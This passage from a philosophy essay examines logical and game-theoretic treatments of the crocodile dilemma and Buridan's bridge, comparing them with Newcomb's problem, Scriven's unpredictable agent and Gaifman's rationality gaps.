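Some philosophers have looked for a reading on which nobody breaks a promise. In a 1991 article on Buridan's bridge that Égré analyses, Jacquette argued that Plato can let Socrates cross or throw him in the river without violating his vow. Given the vow, Socrates' sentence is true if and only if it is false. Jacquette inferred that it is neither true *simpliciter* (roughly, "plainly") nor false *simpliciter*, which he distinguished from being neither true nor false. Plato had sworn what he would do if the sentence was plainly true and what he would do if it was plainly false, but his vow did not cover sentences like this one, so he may do as he likes.

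Jacquette admitted that this requires an assumption about what Plato meant. The assumption isn't outrageous, since people who make promises seldom think about paradoxical cases, and Buridan also wanted an exception for them. But Buridan thought Plato should have stated the exception, while Jacquette thought the promise already included it.

Jacquette's argument is also somewhat circular. The sentence is true if and only if it is false, but only if we assume that Plato keeps his vow. Jacquette uses that assumption to show that the sentence is not plainly true, and then uses this result to show that Plato has not broken the vow. A crocodile that ate the child could use the same defence. Yet if Plato simply throws Socrates in the water, "You will throw me in the water" seems plainly true.

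### Égré's third value

Égré thinks Jacquette was closer than he realised to dialetheism, the view that some sentences are both true and false. Sancho remarks that the man's oath contained as much truth as falsehood, and Égré takes this as a sign that people can reach dialetheism without any theory. Richard Kilvington had come close to this view in the early fourteenth century. He held that no insoluble is absolutely true or absolutely false, and that each is true in one respect and false in another.

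Égré formalizes the idea with three truth values: 1 for plainly true, 0 for plainly false, and ½ for both true and false. The negation of a sentence with value ½ also has value ½. An argument is valid if its conclusion never has value 0 when all its premises have values above 0. This is the definition of validity in the Logic of Paradox, which the philosopher Graham Priest introduced in 1979.

In the crocodile case, the model assigns the value ½ to "the crocodile will return the child". The "keep" answer is the negation of this sentence, so it also has the value ½, and by transparency so does "the prediction is correct". The value of the promise depends on the rule for "if". Under the usual three-valued rule, "if A then B" can have the value ½ when A has ½ and B has 0, so one could accept both A and "if A then B" and still infer a plain falsehood. As one way to avoid this, Égré suggests a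 conditional that William Cooper proposed in 1968. It takes the value of B when A has the value 1 or ½, and the value ½ when A has the value 0. Both halves of the two-way promise, and the promise as a whole, then have the value ½.

In Égré's model, every step of the paradoxical argument is valid, and no premise is plainly false. Even the conclusion, that the crocodile will and will not return the child, has the value ½ and is therefore acceptable. The model makes the promise both true and false, whereas the classical solution rejects it as false.

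Égré leans towards the strict-tolerant account of truth, which is closely related to this model. A sentence is strictly true if its value is 1 and tolerantly true if its value is at least ½. Jacquette's "true *simpliciter*" becomes strict truth. An argument is valid if its conclusion is at least tolerantly true whenever its premises are strictly true. Égré likes this account because it is compatible with both Buridan's view that the oath is not strictly true and the dialetheist's view that it may be tolerantly true. Its drawback is that one cannot always chain valid arguments together, because the conclusion of the first may be only tolerantly true and the second may need a strictly true premise.

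### Does the act settle the matter?

But if the crocodile eventually returns the child, the prediction seems to have been plainly false, and if it never does, plainly true. Égré raises this objection to his own account, using the bridge example.

His reply separates the value of a prediction when someone makes it from the value of the event when it happens. When Socrates speaks, history could continue in several ways. The prediction "You will throw me in the water" has the value 1 at that moment if Plato does so in every possible continuation, 0 if he does so in none, and ½ if he does so in some but not others. Plato is still free to do either, so the value is ½. Once he acts, "Plato throws Socrates in the water" has the value 1 or 0. The two values do not conflict, because they belong to different times.

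Égré accepts that, on this reply, "Plato will throw Socrates in, or he will not" also has only the value ½ at the moment of speaking. Buridan took that sentence to be plainly true, and his proof that the oath is false depends on it.

The reply shows that one can coherently call the prediction both true and false when the mother makes it. But the third value now indicates that the future is open and has little to do with paradox. "You will return the child" also gets ½ if the crocodile might either return or keep the child, and that answer never led to a paradox.

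The reply also doesn't save the promise once the crocodile has acted. Suppose it keeps the child for good, so that "the crocodile returns the child" has the value 0. If the prediction now counts as plainly true, the crocodile has broken its promise. If the prediction keeps its old value of ½, Cooper's conditional gives "if the prediction is correct, the crocodile returns the child" the value 0, so the promise is still broken. If the crocodile returns the child instead, it breaks the other half of the two-way promise in the same way. People usually judge whether a promise was kept after the time for keeping it has passed, and by then Égré's model with Cooper's conditional gives Carroll's verdict.

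### Is the classical solution too simple?

The classical solution is also much simpler, and Égré considers the objection that the bridge is therefore not a real paradox, just an argument with a false premise. In reply, he has Socrates say "What I am saying is false" instead of "You will throw me in the water", and asks what Plato should do then.

Buridan held that the liar sentence is simply false, so he would tell Plato to throw Socrates in. But anyone who thinks that its falsity would make it true again faces a sentence that is true if and only if it is false, and this time nothing Plato does can affect whether it is true. Égré concludes that the problem comes mainly from the existence of sentences that are neither plainly true nor plainly false, rather than from the oath, and that calling the oath false does not get rid of them.

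The example shows that a bridge keeper who promises to respond to the truth of *anything* a traveller says needs a view about the liar paradox, but not that he needs one to deal with the original sentence, which is made true or false by what he does. The two cases may raise similar difficulties, but that is no reason to apply the same solution to both.

Plato swore to respond to the first thing Socrates said, whatever it was about, so Socrates could have caused him a problem by saying "What I am saying is false." That sentence would not cause the crocodile the same problem, because it does not answer the crocodile's question about what it was going to do with the child.

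## Prediction and choice: Newcomb's problem and the crocodile as a game

The crocodile asks the parent to predict a choice it has not yet made. In Newcomb's problem, another well-known puzzle, the person who hopes for a prize makes the choice and someone else predicts it. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, asked readers to imagine a being that has often predicted their choices and, as far as they know, has never been wrong. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, credit that essay with introducing the puzzle to philosophers.

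A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The chooser can take the opaque box alone or take both. Before she chooses, the being predicts what she will do. If it expects her to take only the opaque box, it puts $1 million inside, and if it expects her to take both, it leaves the opaque box empty. It then goes away and cannot change the contents.

| | The being expected one box | The being expected both |
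|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking one box relies on expected value. *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (Slezak, 2005) discusses a version in which the being is right 95% of the time. If this holds whichever choice people make, taking one box is worth 0.95 × $1,000,000, or $950,000, on average. Taking both is worth 0.95 × $1,000 plus 0.05 × $1,001,000, or $51,000. Taking one box would still have the higher expected value with a much less accurate being, as long as it was right more than 50.05% of the time.

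The argument for taking both is that the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and either way both boxes together contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, imagines that the chooser's friends can see into the opaque box. Whatever they see, they want her to take both, and she knows it. So she takes both and finds the opaque box empty. The philosopher David Lewis, who defended taking both, said it was not his fault that people like him didn't get rich, but Gaifman was not convinced.

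### How Newcomb's problem differs from the crocodile

| | Crocodile dilemma | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Who predicts whom? | The parent predicts the crocodile | The being predicts the chooser |
| Who wants the prize? | The parent, who predicts | The chooser, who acts |
| Does the one who acts hear the prediction first? | Yes | No |
| What does the promised prize depend on? | Whether the prediction is correct | What the prediction was |

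The last row matters most. The being decides whether to fill the opaque box based on its prediction, and the contents stay the same even if the prediction is wrong. A wrong prediction makes the chooser unusually lucky or unlucky, but it doesn't break any rule of the game.

Even if the being never makes mistakes, two outcomes are consistent with the rules: she takes one box and finds the million, or she takes both and finds the opaque box empty. The parent's answer "You will return the child" also leaves two consistent outcomes, while the "keep" answer leaves none under the two-way promise. Newcomb's problem is difficult because two sensible principles, maximising expected value and taking whatever is better in every case, recommend different choices.

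### Letting the chooser look

The contradiction comes back if the chooser can see into both boxes and has decided to do the opposite of what the being predicted. If she sees the million, she takes both boxes. If she sees an empty box, she takes only that one, giving up $1,000 to prove the being wrong.

Let F be "the million is in the box" and O be "she takes one box". If the being never makes mistakes, F holds if and only if O does. Because of her resolution, O holds if and only if F does not. So F holds if and only if F does not, just as the crocodile returned the child if and only if it did not. The being's infallibility corresponds to the two-way promise, and her resolution to the "keep" answer.

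Seeing the boxes produces the contradiction only when combined with that resolution. The being needs a fixed point, a prediction that is still correct after the person has responded to it. Whether one exists depends on how she responds to what she sees.

| If she sees the million | If she sees an empty box | Correct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| takes one box | takes one box | "one box" |
| takes both | takes both | "both" |
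| takes one box | takes both | either |
| takes both | takes one box | none |

The contrary chooser in the last row is the only one the being can't predict correctly. A being that has to show such a person its prediction therefore can't be infallible about her. Nozick's being is only almost certain to be right, so it could be wrong about her without contradiction.

### Is Newcomb's problem a disguised liar?

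Slezak thinks that the original problem already contains the contradiction. Slezak (2006), in *Demons, Deceivers And Liars*, supports the "no box" view, on which there is no right choice because the problem itself is incoherent. He approves of a comparison by the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey, who likened such problems to Escher's staircase, which climbs without a break back to where it started. The 2005 paper gives the argument in steps:

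1. I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts.
2. The demon predicts whatever I choose.
3. So I choose the opposite of whatever I choose.

The conclusion resembles the liar sentence, but the first step describes the contrary chooser who can see the boxes. Nozick's chooser wants money and cannot see what the being predicted.

She does have some reason to hope that the being is wrong, because she wins the largest prize, $1,001,000, if she takes both boxes when it expected her to take one. She might therefore decide to take both, then realize that the being will have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. To complete the liar's loop, she would have to switch back to one box, but she has no reason to, because taking both still gets her $1,000 and taking only the empty box gets her nothing.

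Slezak's proposed experiment also counts against him. Electrical activity in the brain begins about 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding, so he suggests using electrodes to detect a choice and fill or empty the box before the subject consciously makes it. If the apparatus worked, each subject would leave with $1 million or $1,000, but no apparatus could produce a contradiction. His more plausible claim is that people get into trouble when they try to include a prediction of their own choice in the reasoning that leads to it.

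### The agent who defies prediction

A self-defeating prediction becomes false because someone announces it. Scriven (1965) pointed out in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* that something similar can happen without an announcement. For example, an insurer might turn down a driver with a bad record. The driver realises that the insurer expects another accident, drives more carefully and proves the insurer wrong.

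Scriven then imagined an agent who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about any difference between the available options. The agent knows what information the predictor has and can work out what follows from it. If the information implies that the agent will choose a particular option, the agent works this out and chooses another. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or none, so the predictor cannot correctly infer the agent's choice from it.

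Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), rejected the reply that the predictor should expect the opposite of whatever the calculation first shows. However many times the predictor reverses the prediction, the agent can work out the final version and defy it.

Their own objection was that Scriven's argument requires both the predictor and the agent to be able to finish their calculations, and they saw no reason to believe that both could. The predictor has to work out what the agent will do, including the agent's attempt to reproduce the prediction, and the agent has to reproduce all of the predictor's work. How much calculation each needs therefore depends on how much the other does. Lewis and Richardson compared this to two countries that each need weapons according to what the other has, where there may be no level of arms that satisfies both.

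If only the predictor finishes calculating, the agent has no prediction to defy, so the prediction can be right. If only the agent finishes, the predictor has to guess. Giving the agent unlimited time does not fix the argument, because the predictor could have unlimited time too, and then both might calculate forever.

This objection does not help the parent in the crocodile dilemma, because the parent says the prediction aloud and a contrary crocodile can defy it without calculating anything. Lewis and Richardson accepted that an announced prediction would fail this way.

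Philosophers now discuss this as the "paradox of predictability". Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, considers a device that acts against any prediction of its behaviour that someone reveals to it. She asks what would happen if an intelligence that knew the position and momentum of every particle in the universe had to tell the device what the device would do.

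In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács uses the paradox to argue against scientific determinism, which she believes rules out free will. Others have used it to defend compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if everything they do is determined. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, argues that the paradox does not support compatibilism.

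The paradox seems a poor guide to free will either way, because even a very simple machine can do the opposite of what it is told it will do. Scriven noted that one could easily program a computer to behave like this. Such a computer could be completely deterministic, and an observer who kept the prediction from it could still be right. If determinism means only that earlier events and the laws of nature settle what happens next, the computer is consistent with determinism. But it is a counterexample to the stronger claim that someone could always correctly announce what will happen.

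### Announcing a probability

Suppose that instead of saying "yes" or "no", the parent announces a probability q that the crocodile will return the child, and a contrary crocodile then returns the child with probability 1 − q. If the parent says 80%, for example, the true probability becomes 20%. The announcement is correct only if q = 1 − q, so the only fixed point is q = 1/2.

A yes-or-no prediction allows the announced probability q to be only 1 or 0. The crocodile responds to 1 with 0 and to 0 with 1, so neither is a fixed point. If q can also take any value in between, there is a fixed point, because the true probability falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as q rises from 0 to 1, and the two must be equal somewhere. Any other response that changes without a jump also has a fixed point, since the true probability cannot start below 0 or end above 1.

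The economist Herbert Simon applied this idea to elections in 1954. Scriven reports that Simon showed a published election forecast could in principle be exactly right even if it affected how people voted. Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote without a forecast, but loses one percentage point for every point the forecast puts her above 50%. A forecast of 60% would be wrong, because she would then get only 50%. With a forecast of 55%, she would lose five points and get exactly 55%.

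Scriven objected that voters' response may jump at 50%, where the forecast winner changes. Suppose instead that 15% of the electorate desert this candidate as soon as a forecast shows her winning. Any forecast above 50% leaves her with 45%, and any other forecast leaves her with 60%, so no forecast can be right. If only 5% desert her, a forecast of 55% is correct again.

Scriven also claimed that his contrary agent could defy predictions about frequencies. If the predictor says that the agent will do something r% of the time, the agent can do it (100 − r)% of the time. But this is the crocodile's rule again, and it fails at 50%, where the prediction comes true. To make every prediction wrong, the agent needs a rule with a jump, such as a crocodile always returning the child when the announced probability of return is 50% or less and never returning it when the probability is higher.

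The parent still cannot get the child back under the two-way promise by announcing q = 1/2. If that announcement were correct, the crocodile would have to return the child for certain, making the probability 1 and the announcement wrong. If the announcement is wrong, the crocodile must keep the child, making the probability 0, which is consistent with the announcement being wrong. An honest crocodile therefore keeps the child. The same happens with any announced probability strictly between 0 and 1. A contrary crocodile therefore differs from one that keeps a two-way promise, although a plain "You will not return it" causes trouble with both.

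### Gaifman's rationality gap

Gaifman found a similar loop in choices by people who are not contrary. In his main example, Adam can take one box containing $10 or two boxes containing $20 in total. A completely trustworthy man promises him a $100 bonus if he acts irrationally. Taking one box looks irrational, so Adam might do it for the bonus. But if he expects $100 from it, taking one box is rational, and he does not earn the bonus. Taking two boxes leads to the same problem.

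Gaifman called this a rationality gap, by analogy with sentences that are neither true nor false. No option can count as the rational one, because choosing any option makes another one better.

Gaifman also gave an example with an announced prediction. Eve is deciding whether to lend money to Clive. Cassandra, who has an excellent record, warns that he may not repay it but predicts that Eve will lend it anyway. Eve gives 80% weight to Cassandra's opinion and 20% to her own. With Gaifman's numbers, the expected value of lending is then −0.86, so she should refuse. But refusing would make Cassandra's prediction about her wrong. If Eve then reduces Cassandra's weight to 70%, the expected value becomes +0.36 and she should lend. Lending would confirm the prediction, restore Cassandra's credibility and make refusing better again.

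Gaifman's remedy was a principle of acyclicity. People's reasons for choosing an option can refer to the option, but not to their choosing it, unless they want to show someone else what they have chosen. Adam must therefore ignore the bonus and take the $20. Eve must not treat her own decision as evidence about the expert helping her make it, so she refuses the loan. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had already argued that people should not assign probabilities to their own choices while deliberating, and Gaifman showed that this follows from his principle.

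### Gerogiorgakis's game

In *Mind the Croc!* (2016), the philosopher Stamatios Gerogiorgakis argued that the crocodile dilemma is a counterexample to Gaifman's remedy. He treated the dilemma as a game between the parents and the crocodile. Spalding quotes several steps of his argument in *What Logic And Game Theory Says About The Crocodile Paradox* (2025).

The parents' two possible predictions and the crocodile's two possible acts give four pairs of strategies. Gerogiorgakis looked for a Nash equilibrium, which Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma* defines as an outcome where no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. He found one in which the parents predict that the crocodile will eat the child, and it does. The parents don't regret that prediction, whatever the crocodile does.

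Simple payoffs can produce this result. Suppose the parents score 2 if they get the child back, 1 if they lose the child but have a rightful claim because they predicted the loss, and 0 if they lose the child without a claim. The crocodile scores 1 if it eats the child and 0 otherwise.

| Parents' prediction | Crocodile eats the child | Crocodile returns the child |
|---|---|---|
| "You will eat it" | parents 1, crocodile 1 | parents 2, crocodile 0 |
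| "You will return it" | parents 0, crocodile 1 | parents 2, crocodile 0 |

The equilibrium is at the top left, because the parents would lose a point by changing their prediction and the crocodile would lose its meal by returning the child.

The difficulty Gerogiorgakis identified is that the prediction is correct in this outcome, so the crocodile has to return the child. Returning the child makes the prediction wrong, so the crocodile may eat the child after all, and the reasoning repeats. He concluded that there are two pairs of strategies, each making the other the better choice, and that the parents therefore face a rationality gap. Yet the parents have followed both Gaifman's and Spohn's rules, because their reasons for the prediction concern only the crocodile's behaviour and the outcomes, not their own choosing.

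He seems right that those rules do not forbid the parents' prediction. They may not even forbid the crocodile's reasoning, because the crocodile's act makes the prediction correct, and Gaifman allows reasons to refer to acts. But it is hard to see why the parents have a rationality gap. The argument appears to alternate between the two pairs in the top row, where the parents make the same prediction and only the crocodile's act changes.

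It is also doubtful that the crocodile would cycle between eating the child and returning it. In the table, it eats the child and breaks its promise. Suppose breaking a promise also lowers its score by h. Under the two-way promise, it breaks its word whatever it does after the "keep" answer, so it scores 1 − h for eating the child and −h for returning it. Eating is better by one point however much it values its honour, as Carroll concluded without any numbers. The only way to restore the cycle would be to make breaking the promise impossible, but then the crocodile could do neither act, whereas a cycle needs two possible acts that each make the other better.

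Under the one-way promise, the penalty h does affect the crocodile's choice. After the "keep" answer, the crocodile scores 1 − h for eating the child and 0 for returning it, so it returns the child if h is greater than 1.
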